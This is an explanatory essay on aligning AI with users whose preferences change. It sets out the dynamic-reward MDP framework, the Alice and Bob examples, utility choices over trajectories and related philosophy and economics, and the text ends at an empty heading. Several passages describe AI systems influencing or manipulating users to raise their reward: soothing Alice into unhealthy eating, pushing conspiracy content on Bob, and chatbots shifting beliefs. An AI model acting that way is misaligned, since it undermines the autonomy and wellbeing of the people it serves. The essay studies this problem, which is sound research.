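# Whose preferences should an AI system optimise when they change during interaction?

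## The problem: an assistant and a person who changes

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to the preferences of the people they serve. The usual methods represent a person's preferences with one fixed reward function, which scores everything the system might do, and train the system to maximise its total score. But people change their minds about food, politics and friends while using an AI system, sometimes because of the system itself. Developers then need a rule for choosing which of a person's successive preferences to use when evaluating each part of the interaction, and a fixed reward function doesn't provide one.

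*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with the case of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and tells it to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. Alice gave the first instructions for situations like this one, and they are useless to her if the assistant drops them as soon as she asks for a burger. But she is also an adult choosing her own dinner, and it is hard to see how overruling her would respect her autonomy.

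The problem gets worse when the assistant helps cause the change. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than steadily encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and Alice drifts into eating unhealthy food routinely, feels no guilt about it, and is truly satisfied. She now endorses what the assistant did, though before the change she would have been horrified by it and called it manipulation.

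Carroll and colleagues compare this with the long-studied problem of combining many people's preferences. In both cases, somebody has to weigh preferences that conflict. But unlike an election, which doesn't normally determine who the voters will be, Alice's assistant helps determine the preferences by which she will later judge it.

An AI system can influence people in this way even if nobody designed it to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather talk about a recent emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned the partner at random regardless of their answer. The conversation lasted five minutes, and the AI was instructed only to be supportive and empathetic. Among the 944 people in the analysis, those who got the AI became more willing to choose it again, including those who had asked for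 a human. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI (981 participants), short daily conversations shifted preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. Some of that shift may be a change in people's beliefs about what an AI can do rather than in what they want, but either way, using the product changed the answers they gave at the end of the month.

### The ordinary model: one reward function throughout

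The usual mathematical model of a system that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the world is in some state $s$, which must contain everything about the past that affects the future. The system takes an action $a$, the world moves to a next state $s'$, and the step produces a reward, a single number $R(s, a, s')$. The next state can depend on chance, so a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state. In a crude model of Alice's assistant, the state would be the time of day and the contents of the fridge, the actions would be placing an order and refusing to place it, and the reward would measure how good that order or refusal was.

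A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that tells the system which action to take in each situation. The horizon, $H$, is the number of steps over which the system optimises. Some interactions have no fixed length (the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a conversation with a chatbot as an example), but the models below all run for a known number of steps, from step 0 to step $H-1$. The best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards:

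$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

The expectation is an average over all the ways the interaction could go under that policy, with each way weighted by its probability.

Because the system maximises a sum of rewards, it can do better by accepting a low reward now to reach a state that brings higher rewards later. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans. The robot gets no reward while it recharges, but it avoids a penalty of 3 for running flat and can collect more cans afterwards. This trade-off is harmless in the robot's case, but it becomes a problem when the system gets higher rewards later by changing a person.

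In the formula above, the states and actions carry a time index but $R$ does not, so the same function scores every step. The textbook chapter explains that the reward defines the task and must therefore lie outside the agent, where the agent cannot alter it at will. This assumption is sensible in the soda can example but fails for Alice, because the assistant soothes her worry and she then scores the same burger differently.

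### A reward function that can change

Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption in their dynamic reward MDP, or DR-MDP, where the person's reward function can change and the AI can influence it. An ordinary MDP has states, actions, a transition function and a reward function. The DR-MDP adds a set $\Theta$ of evaluative states. A person's evaluative state, $\theta$, is everything in them at a given time that affects how they judge what the AI does. Carroll and colleagues call it the cognitive state and let it include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences because, they argue, current methods for learning a reward function from a person's feedback pick up all of these together. In what follows, a "self" is the person in one evaluative state, so an earlier self and a later self are the same person at different times.

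This changes the transition function to $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, so one action can change both the world and the person. It also replaces the single reward function $R$ with a family of reward functions, one $R_\theta$ for each evaluative state $\theta$.

Each $R_\theta$ scores every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different evaluative state. The model needs this to represent Alice, because her first instruction was a judgement about evenings when she would no longer care about her health. Worried Alice and hungry Alice both have a score for "the assistant orders fast food on a night when I want it", but the scores differ.

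Carroll and colleagues argue that we can't settle whose preferences to optimise by treating $\theta$ as one more feature of the world, like the contents of the fridge, and going back to a single reward function that takes it into account. That function would have to give one number to a step that begins with the person in $\theta_t$ and ends with them in $\theta_{t+1}$. If those two selves disagree about the step, somebody has to decide how the number depends on each of them before writing the function.

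Carroll and colleagues also make two simplifying assumptions. The first is that every evaluative state in $\Theta$ is reachable, meaning that at least one policy has some chance of bringing it about, so the set excludes ideal selves whom the person could never become. The second is that the AI knows the reward functions and how they change. This is false of real systems. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), which builds on the DR-MDP, treats a person's preferences and beliefs as hidden quantities that a system has to infer from behaviour, feedback and language. But the second assumption is useful here, because if it remains unclear what the AI should do even when it knows exactly what every self wants, better measurement will not settle the question.

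The full record of one interaction is a trajectory, $\xi$. It lists, in order, the state of the world, the person's evaluative state and the AI's action at each step, and ends with the world state and evaluative state that the last action leaves behind:

$$\xi = (s_0, \theta_0, a_0,\; s_1, \theta_1, a_1,\; \dots,\; s_H, \theta_H)$$

### Bob and the conspiracy content

The smallest example of the difficulty also comes from Carroll and colleagues, and it reappears in later comparisons. Bob uses a system that, at each step, can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. He is in one of two evaluative states, natural or influenced, and starts in the natural one. Nothing else in the world changes, so the state $s$ can be ignored.

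| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score for the step | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's score for the step | −100 | +100 |
| Bob's state at the next step | natural | influenced |

Later calculations depend on the order of events within a step. At step $t$ Bob is in state $\theta_t$, the AI acts, and then Bob moves to $\theta_{t+1}$. Bob is therefore always in his natural state when the AI first shows him conspiracy content, and he can be in the influenced state from step 1 at the earliest. If the AI then does nothing for one step, he returns to his natural state.

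Both rows of scores apply at every step, whichever state Bob is in. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants it always to show him the material, even if he stops being one. Carroll and colleagues chose numbers that Bob might give if asked, in each state, to value every possible step. They think it plausible that someone with a low opinion of conspiracy theorists would object most of all to being shown conspiracy theories after becoming one.

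Real people are harder to change than Bob, but AI can still influence them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. With the standard version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one conversation in favour raised belief by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, and one against lowered it by about 13. A second conversation that rebutted the false claims then lowered belief by about 15 points, to slightly below where it had started. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to argue for the theories. These experiments changed people's beliefs, and it took a correction to reverse the change, whereas Bob recovers if the system leaves him alone. The example simplifies both points but keeps the feature that matters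 here, which is that the system's action determines which version of Bob it deals with at the next step.

We need a baseline to say that an AI influenced someone. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, which is to always do nothing. They assume that such a policy exists, though for some real products it is hard to say what it would be. The person's evaluative states evolve under the inaction policy, possibly with some randomness. Another policy influences the person if it gives the sequence of evaluative states a different probability distribution from the one under inaction.

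Under the inaction policy, Bob is certain to be natural at every step. A policy that shows him content at step 0 makes him influenced at step 1, so it influences him. Carroll and colleagues compare the sequence $\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1}$, which ends with the state Bob is in when the AI takes its last action and leaves out the state that this action produces. Their formal definition therefore doesn't count a policy that does nothing until the final step and then shows him content as influence, although Bob ends up influenced.

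### Why Bob's two selves cannot both have their way

A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it maximises the expected sum of rewards when $R_\theta$ scores every step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every evaluative state the person could reach.

Bob's case is normatively ambiguous, and the table is enough to show it. Suppose the system shows content on $k$ of the $H$ steps. Natural Bob gives +10 to each of the $H-k$ quiet steps and −100 to each of the others:

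$$10(H-k) - 100k = 10H - 110k$$

This is highest when $k = 0$. Influenced Bob's total for the same interaction is

$$100k - 100(H-k) = 200k - 100H$$

which is highest when $k = H$. Natural Bob's best policy never shows content and influenced Bob's best policy always does. They already disagree about step 0, so no policy satisfies both, however short the interaction. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone scores +30 by natural Bob's standards and −300 by influenced Bob's. Showing him content throughout scores −300 and +300.

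Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity depends on the reward values. If influenced Bob gave −100 to both actions, he would be equally unhappy with every policy, so natural Bob's favourite would be optimal for both of them. An ordinary MDP can never be ambiguous in this sense because it amounts to a DR-MDP with only one evaluative state and therefore no conflicting evaluations.

The ambiguity remains even if natural Bob's 100 points and influenced Bob's 100 points don't measure the same amount of anything. If we divide all of influenced Bob's scores by a thousand, he still ranks the policies in the same order, so the two selves still want incompatible things. Whether the scales are comparable matters only if someone proposes to resolve the conflict by adding up the scores.

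### Choosing a utility is choosing a judge

An AI has to follow some policy all the same. Carroll and colleagues consider rules that take the form of a utility function over trajectories, $U(\xi)$, which gives each whole trajectory one score. The optimal policy is then the one that maximises the expected value of $U(\xi)$. (Once somebody has fixed $U$, the DR-MDP turns back into an ordinary decision problem.)

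Here is a three-step trajectory in which the system shows content, then does nothing, then shows content again.

| Step | Bob's state when the AI acts | Action | Natural Bob's score | Influenced Bob's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | natural | show content | −100 | +100 |
| 1 | influenced | do nothing | +10 | −100 |
| 2 | natural | show content | −100 | +100 |

The table has six scores, and the record of events doesn't determine which of them count. The total is −190 if natural Bob judges all three steps and +100 if influenced Bob does. If a different self may judge each step, the total can range from −300 (taking the harsher judge every time) to +210 (taking the kinder one). These totals differ only because the choice of judge differs, since the events and each self's scores for them stay the same.

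The function $U(\xi)$ encodes that choice. It can evaluate every step by one self's preferences, divide the steps among several selves, or combine their scores with weights. It can also use the preferences of a self who never appears in the trajectory but could have. In the DR-MDP framework, each such function defines a different notion of alignment with Bob. Kanwal and Tran reach the same conclusion about alignment in general, which they call underdetermined without an assumption about which of a person's evolving preferences should count.

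The choice of judge also affects what the AI will do to Bob. Carroll and colleagues say that a utility function creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person, in the sense given above. If influenced Bob judges every step, the only optimal policy shows content from the start, so there is an influence incentive in any interaction of two or more steps. If natural Bob judges every step, the inaction policy is optimal, so there is no influence incentive.

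This definition of an influence incentive depends only on what happens to the person when the optimisation succeeds. The system need not aim to influence the person, although other definitions in the literature require something closer to that. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards a policy purely for being random, regardless of the person. With Bob, the system would toss a fair coin at every step, and over three steps there is a three-in-four chance that he becomes a conspiracy theorist before the last toss. Carroll and colleagues count that as an influence incentive too.

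## What choosing a utility over trajectories settles

Once someone has chosen $U(\xi)$, changing preferences no longer need special mathematics. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any DR-MDP and any utility function over its trajectories, there is an ordinary MDP, with one fixed reward function, that has exactly the same optimal policies. Each choice of $U$, and so each notion of alignment, therefore defines a standard planning problem for the AI.

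### Building the ordinary problem

An ordinary reward function scores one step at a time, whereas $U$ can depend on anything that happened during the interaction. The proof stores the whole interaction in the state so that the reward can depend on it too.

1. Put the history into the state. At step $t$ the new state is the record so far, $h_t = (s_0, \theta_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, \theta_t)$.
2. Keep the same dynamics. When the AI acts, the world and the person change with the same probabilities as before, and the record grows by the action, the new world state and the new evaluative state.
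3. Give zero reward until the last step, then pay $U(\xi)$.

In symbols, the new reward function is

$$\dot{R}(h_t, a_t, h_{t+1}) = \begin{cases} U(h_{t+1}) & \text{if } t = H-1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The last record, $h_H$, is the full trajectory $\xi$. The length of a record shows which step it belongs to, so one function can cover every step. The rewards along any trajectory add up to $U(\xi)$, because all but one are zero. Each policy also produces each trajectory with the same probability in both problems, so its expected total reward in the new problem equals its expected utility in the old one. The two problems therefore rank all policies identically and have the same optimal policies.

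The paper's proof bases the reward on a record that ends at the last action and so omits $\theta_H$, the person's final state. Some utility functions depend on $\theta_H$, so the version above gives the reward after the person reaches that state. The equivalence also requires allowing policies in the original problem to depend on the history, since policies in the new one can.

### Bob over two steps

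Over two steps, Bob's record starts at "natural" and can take two forms after the first action and four after the second. The last three columns below show possible choices of $U$. The real-time objective scores each step by the preferences Bob holds when the AI acts. The initial objective scores both steps by his preferences at the start, and the final objective scores both by his preferences at the end.

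| Actions | Bob's states | Real-time | Initial | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, nothing | natural, natural, natural | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| nothing, show | natural, natural, influenced | −90 | −90 | 0 |
| show, nothing | natural, influenced, natural | −200 | −90 | −90 |
| show, show | natural, influenced, influenced | 0 | −200 | +200 |

We can solve each version by working backwards. Under the real-time objective, if the system starts by doing nothing, its best second action is to do nothing again (+20 rather than −90). If it starts by showing content, its best second action is to show more (0 rather than −200). Since +20 is better than 0, the system does nothing both times. Under the final objective, the same reasoning gives +20 for starting with nothing and +200 for starting with content, so the system shows Bob content twice.

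A system that is optimal under the initial objective also leaves Bob alone, but it responds to mistakes differently from one that is optimal under the real-time objective. If a glitch shows Bob conspiracy content at the first step, the first system stops showing it, while the second continues. Watching either system run normally would not reveal this difference.

The states, transitions and method of solution are the same in all three columns, and nothing in the calculation favours one of them. The theorem would apply equally well to a fourth column that assigns 1 if Bob ends up a conspiracy theorist and 0 otherwise, which ignores what any version of Bob wants. It proves that a fixed reward function can represent any choice of $U$, but gives no reason to make one choice rather than another. Carroll and colleagues argue that the formal structure of a DR-MDP may not contain such a reason. They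 compare the choice with scalarisation in problems with several objectives, such as speed and cost, where somebody has to make a value judgement to combine the scores into one number.

Training an AI on a fixed reward function isn't inherently wrong, even when people change. If there is a correct way to weigh all of a person's selves, a fixed reward function could express it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is one, or that developers could learn it from human feedback if there were.

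### How much history the state needs

The proof stores everything because it has to work for every possible $U$. Many choices need less. For the real-time objective, the current world state and $\theta_t$ are enough, because together they determine who judges the next step and what that self's score is. The initial objective needs one more item, the person's starting state $\theta_0$, if different users start in different states. (It still needs $\theta_t$, although that self has no say in the scoring, because $\theta_t$ affects what happens next.)

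The final objective requires more information in the state, because the preferences used to evaluate the first step aren't known until the last step. Suppose the interaction with Bob has three steps and two have passed. If the system did nothing both times, the best last action is to do nothing again, for +30 rather than −100. If it showed him content and then did nothing, Bob is back in his natural state with one step left, as in the first case, but the best last action is now to show him content, for +100 rather than −80. A state that holds only the current $\theta$ and the time is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine the best action.

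The system can keep a running total for each self instead of storing the full record. Each total is the score that self would assign to all the steps so far, and the reward at the end is the total for $\theta_H$. For Bob that means storing two numbers, whereas a twenty-step interaction has over a million possible full records. Carroll and colleagues leave open which utility functions, in general, let the system store less than the full record. They expect the final objective to be one of the two hardest to optimise among the eight they compare.

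Researchers have also studied what a reward function can express when the state cannot include history. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of the task "always go in the same direction", which a Markovian reward, one that depends only on the current step, cannot express. If always going left and always going right are both optimal under such a reward, then left and right are both optimal actions in every state, so a policy that goes left in some states and right in others is also optimal. Storing the history in the state solves this because the reward can then check at the end whether all the moves matched.

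But this solution changes the state space as well as the reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) takes the environment's states as given, and notes that rewards based on history raise the question of whether the state space must change too. The solution may also make optimisation harder. In the construction above, no record occurs twice in one interaction, so a system that learns by trial and error has little experience of any particular state. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies many objectives that Markovian rewards cannot specify, but does not examine how much harder the more expressive alternatives are to optimise.

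### Putting the evaluative state into the state

The theorem also helps assess the common reply that developers could simply add $\theta$ to the state and write a single reward function, $R(s_t, \theta_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$. Carroll and colleagues point out that this reply can be read in two ways.

On one reading, the reward for a step is the score the person gives it in their current state, $\theta_t$. This adopts the real-time objective without arguing for it, since the self at the end of the step, $\theta_{t+1}$, could equally well be the judge. If Bob's self at the start of each step judges it, the system leaves him alone in a two-step interaction, as the table above shows. If his self at the end judges it, showing content always earns +100 and doing nothing always earns +10, so the system shows him content at every step, even in a one-step interaction. Both rules use the same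 state and a single reward function, so including $\theta$ in the state doesn't justify the real-time objective, though there may be good arguments for it.

On the other reading, the reply only recommends a format and leaves the function $R$ open. The theorem confirms that this version is correct, but somebody still has to choose $R$, which is the same task as choosing $U$.

One advantage of using the DR-MDP to set out that choice is that it keeps the judgements of selves who aren't present. Bob's case involves eight judgements, because each of his two selves has a view on each of two actions in each of two states. A reward function that uses only the current self's judgements keeps four. One of the four it drops is natural Bob's objection to the system showing him conspiracy content when he has become a conspiracy theorist and is enjoying it. That objection may deserve no weight, but a developer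 can't consider that question if the model leaves the objection out.

### What a score for each trajectory leaves out

The framework scores each trajectory and then averages the scores, which rules out some reasonable ideas about how to treat a person with conflicting selves. Suppose somebody thinks the fair solution is to toss a coin between natural Bob's favourite policy and influenced Bob's. The expected utility of the coin toss is the average of the expected utilities of the two policies, so it can never exceed the higher of them, and no $U(\xi)$ can make the toss the only optimal policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* makes the same point about rock, paper, scissors, where no Markovian reward makes an equal mixture of the three moves uniquely optimal. The framework also excludes the objective mentioned earlier that rewards a policy purely for being random, because a single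 trajectory doesn't reveal whether the policy that produced it was random.

Two of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare don't fit the plain form either. One allows only policies that keep the probabilities of the person's evaluative states the same as under inaction. The other allows only policies that every reachable self rates, on average, at least as high as inaction. Both conditions concern probabilities or averages across many possible trajectories. If half of all new cyclists lose interest within a year without an AI coach, the record of one coached cyclist who lost interest doesn't show whether the coach changed the odds. Developers can still impose such conditions and maximise a utility function subject to them, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover that combination.

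### Whether the moments add up

Nearly all the candidates build $U$ by adding up scores for individual steps. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes additive utility, but note that the assumption rules out no utility function if the state can include the history, because the last step's score can then cover the whole trajectory. This defends the general framework, but it doesn't help the particular candidates, because each score $R_\theta$ depends on only one step. Natural Bob might not mind a single conspiracy video but strongly object to a second. A score for a single step can't express that unless the state records how many he has already seen.

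Philosophers of wellbeing have disputed the same assumption about whole lives. In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin rejected the "totting-up model", in which we evaluate a way of life by adding many small, short-term utilities. He thought we have to compare ways of living as wholes. But as J. David Velleman points out in *Well-Being and Time* (1991), Griffin then values the parts of a life by what they contribute to the whole, so the values of the parts still add up to the value of the whole. A designer could accept Griffin's point and still use a sum of step scores, but would have to evaluate the whole trajectory first and then divide the result among the steps.

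Velleman denies that a life's value must equal the sum even then. He imagines one life that begins in deprivation and rises to success and a peaceful retirement, and another that begins blissfully and declines into misery. We can match every moment in one with an equally good moment in the other, yet most people would think the improving life better. Velleman doubts that this is because they assume joys and miseries are more intense later in life. If asked to explain their preference, they would more likely say that they care about the direction of the life.

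Applied to Alice, the objection is that three months of eating badly followed by three of eating well might be better for her than the reverse, even if one self judges all six months and the scores add up to the same total. A designer could add a bonus for improvement, but this would not satisfy Velleman, who thinks the value of a period also depends on how its events are related. A politician's years of struggle mean one thing if they lead to an election victory and another if a lottery win cuts them short, although the politician may be equally well off at every moment in both cases. Alice's recovery might mean more to her if she worked for it than if the assistant had quietly changed her grocery order. A sufficiently complicated $U(\xi)$ could take account of this, since a trajectory records events and actions as well as scores. It could not take account of events before or after the interaction,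 which on Velleman's view can change what the interaction contributed to her life.

Velleman also argues that when we judge how well someone is doing at a particular moment, we set aside how that moment interacts with the rest of their life, just as we set aside their health when we judge their finances. He concludes that such separate judgements don't add up to an overall one. He thinks people have interests both in how each moment goes and in how their life goes, and that neither overrides the other. If he is right, even a $U$ that doesn't sum over moments faces a difficulty, because it has to put both kinds of interest into one number.

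Philosophers still disagree about whether the value of a life depends only on the value of each of its moments. *A new well-being atomism* (2022) defends this view against philosophers who stress narrative and the relationships between moments. The view doesn't by itself require that the value of a life be the sum of the values of its moments.

These arguments are about wellbeing, whereas the scores in a DR-MDP represent a person's evaluations of what the AI does. A developer who wants an assistant to follow Alice's wishes one request at a time can add up her scores without taking a position on what makes a life go well. But treating the total as a measure of how good those six months were for her requires such a position.

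## Changed preferences, changed beliefs and noise

The evaluative states behind the scores in $U(\xi)$ mix a person's preferences with their beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever a developer would get by applying the best available learning technique to that person now. On this definition, Alice's reward function changes when she stops caring about her health. It also changes when she comes to believe that burgers are harmless, when she is hungry, and when she gives a careless answer that the technique treats as accurate.

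A developer can correct Alice's false belief, wait for her hunger to pass, or repeat a question she misread. If her preferences themselves have changed, none of this will help, and someone has to decide whether to judge the system by her earlier or later preferences.

### Five explanations for a changed answer

Suppose Alice said in January that she would rather have salad than a burger for dinner, and in June she says the opposite. Here are five possible explanations, with a test case for each.

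| What changed | What it means | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Basic preference | What she wants for its own sake when she compares fully described outcomes | She knows as much about both dinners as she did in January, is rested and not especially hungry, and chooses the burger every time |
| Belief | What she thinks is true of the options | She thinks the burger is low in salt, and goes back to salad when she reads the label |
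| Mood or bodily state | A passing condition, such as hunger or stress, that makes some things more attractive | She wants the burger after skipping lunch and the salad the next day, and has learned nothing in between |
| Satiation | She has recently had enough of something | She turns down salad because she ate one at lunch, as she would have done in January |
| Only the answer | Carelessness, near-indifference or the wording of the question | She answers the same question twice in ten minutes and contradicts herself |

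Satiation is the easiest case to handle. Alice's ranking of whole days' meals, such as "one salad and one burger" against "two salads", never changed, so a designer can record what she has eaten as part of the world state and keep her reward function unchanged.

Changes in the answer alone are harder to detect than the table suggests, because some of them are systematic. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when it is described by the chance of surviving than by the chance of dying, even though the probabilities are identical. Repeating a question in the same words would never reveal this effect. The explanation for a choice can also change over time. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. Alice might order burgers in February because she is hungry,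 and by June order them because she has come to like them.

Carroll and colleagues think that hunger, satiation and changes of belief should generally not count as changes in the reward function. But a designer who wants to exclude them has to model them separately, which requires further value judgements. Suppose the model tracks Alice's beliefs and scores each dinner by what she believes about it. The assistant can then raise its score by telling her that burgers are good for her. The designer could prevent this by scoring each dinner as she would if her beliefs were correct, but that is a value judgement too, because it puts the preferences she would have with correct beliefs ahead of those she has now.

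Separating beliefs from preferences can resolve a conflict between the natural and influenced selves. Suppose Bob only ever wants accurate information, and influenced Bob differs from natural Bob only in believing the conspiracy theories. If both selves knew the facts, they would agree that the system should leave Bob alone. But if influenced Bob enjoys the material whether or not it is true, knowing the facts would not resolve the conflict. Bob's table of scores is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

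### Theories on which something stays fixed

Some economists have denied that basic preferences change at all. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They argued that when people's behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, both broadly defined.

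Their main example is someone who wants to hear more good music the more of it they have heard. It looks as though the person's taste has shifted. Stigler and Becker suggest instead that what people want is music appreciation, which they produce from listening time and skill:

$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \dots, E_j)$$

Here $M_j$ is the appreciation someone gets at age $j$, $t_j$ is the time they spend listening, $S_j$ is their skill, and $E_j$ is the effect of their education. Past listening builds skill, so each hour produces more appreciation. The person consumes more appreciation because each unit takes less time, while their taste for it stays the same. Past heroin use has the opposite effect and makes euphoria harder to produce, so a user who is unwilling to give up much euphoria will take more heroin and still get less euphoria.

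If this were true of everyone, a single utility function could judge a whole interaction, because the person doing the judging would never really change. But Stigler and Becker defend stable tastes as a productive assumption for economists and say that it does not permit direct proof. It is also hard to refute, since we can explain almost any new choice by adding some unobserved skill to the function. (Their further claim that tastes are similar between people is easier to test. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), a field experiment that uses their framework and their title, found considerable differences between people.)

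Alice's first instruction is a problem for the theory. If all her choices follow one far-sighted utility function, January Alice and June Alice agree about what she should eat in June, so January Alice has no reason to tell the assistant to refuse June Alice's requests. The instruction makes sense only if she expects to make mistakes later or to want something else.

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, let preferences change but explain the changes by something that stays fixed. On their account, a person in a given situation ranks options by the properties that are motivationally salient, meaning those the person focuses on when forming a preference. Write $M$ for the set of salient properties. The person weakly prefers $x$ to $y$ when

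$$\{P \in M : x \text{ has } P\} \;\geq\; \{P \in M : y \text{ has } P\}$$

The symbol $\geq$ stands for the person's weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties and stays the same as $M$ changes.

*A model of non-informational preference change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) argues that the standard theory, which explains changed preferences by new information, can't account for some changes. In its example, a person is choosing between cakes. Their weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties, puts "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither. When both properties are salient, this person prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy. If health stops being salient, the preference reverses, because the healthy cake no longer has any property that counts. The person has learned nothing new about the cakes.

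Alice's case fits this account well. The assistant soothed her worries, so health stopped influencing her choices, although she may know as much about burgers as before. In that case, correcting her beliefs would not change her choices. Her weighing relation is stable, but it doesn't determine what the assistant should do until somebody decides which properties ought to be salient. Making all of them salient is often sensible, but that choice also needs a defence, because a person recovering from an eating disorder may be better off when calories stop being salient.

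### The hope of finding one true preference

Many people would hope that one true reward function lies behind Alice's changing answers, representing what she wants from the assistant once we take all her selves into account. Carroll and colleagues doubt that it exists, but they consider two ways to find it. A developer could model the errors in Alice's feedback and subtract them, or put her in a position where she makes no errors.

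Modelling the errors requires a theory of how people's choices depend on what they want. The most common one, Boltzmann rationality, treats people as noisy but unbiased. They usually choose the better option, and make more mistakes when the options are close in value:

$$P(\text{burger}) = \frac{e^{R(\text{burger})}}{e^{R(\text{burger})} + e^{R(\text{salad})}}$$

If Alice orders the burger on eight evenings out of ten, this formula implies that she values it $\ln 4$, or about 1.4 units, more than the salad. But if she really prefers salad and orders burgers because she usually gets home too hungry to care, the formula gives the wrong answer, and more data only makes the developer more confident in it. Carroll and colleagues note that a system that assumes Boltzmann rationality may similarly infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that people want flattery from chatbots. They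 think that writing down a complete model of human bias would be very hard, and that learning people's biases and preferences together is difficult even under favourable assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's preferences from their rationality and biases. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the person's reward function and $p$ is a "planner" that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Their theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

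The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$. If Alice always orders burgers, all of these descriptions fit her behaviour perfectly:

- She wants burgers and acts rationally to get them.
- She wants nothing at all, and orders burgers regardless.
- She hates burgers, and always does whatever she hates most.

The theorem already assumes that the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer won't help. Answering a question is also behaviour, so asking her won't help either unless we assume something about her answers.

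We might expect to rule out the odd descriptions because they are so contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude them. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. All three descriptions are close to the minimum, because each adds very little to a bare record of what Alice does, whereas a realistic account of her desires and biases takes longer to write. Any realistic account also has an opposite of about the same length, in which she wants the reverse and plans in reverse. (This part of the argument falls short of a full proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.)

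These results concern a person whose reward function is fixed, and change makes the problem worse. An observer who sees Alice choose salads in January and burgers in June could infer that her wants have changed, or that they are the same and she has developed a bias.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" that observation alone cannot supply, such as the assumption that people judge their own interests badly when they are very hungry. The theorem therefore shows that a developer who treats June Alice's burgers as a bias, rather than as a new preference, has made a value judgement, much like the one involved in choosing $U(\xi)$. People evidently share many normative assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational, so the theorem doesn't show that inferring what someone wants is hopeless.

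The other approach is to find out what Alice would say if she were fully informed, calm and impartial. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed such idealised preferences as a target for alignment, but they are hard to use as feedback because nobody can put Alice in that position. Carroll and colleagues note that one well-known version requires the judge to be omniscient.

They conclude that developers will in practice have to work with learned reward functions that change, or at least appear to. This seems right if the goal is to recover a person's entire true reward function, but developers can still remove particular errors. They can ask Alice a question twice, vary the wording, show her the label, or wait until after dinner. Each method relies on an assumption about which of her answers to trust, but Alice herself would probably accept these assumptions.

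### How much people change without any AI

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people change their answers to the same moral question. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and six of these appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks.

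On average, people changed their answers to the repeated questions between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. They did so most often on questions with many trade-offs. The study measured people's moral preferences as expressed in their choices. No AI tried to influence them, so none of the change was due to AI. Studies that do involve AI need a comparison group partly because people's answers change this much anyway.

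It is hard to say how much of this was noise. The 6–20% figure combines repeats within one session, where a real change of values is unlikely, with repeats days apart. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and found that the models for two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was weak ($\rho = -0.12$), but it suggests that some people gradually changed how they made decisions. About half the participants tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI should follow their later choices, or may have grown tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. The choices are consistent with both explanations, which is the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

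### Beliefs that respond to evidence

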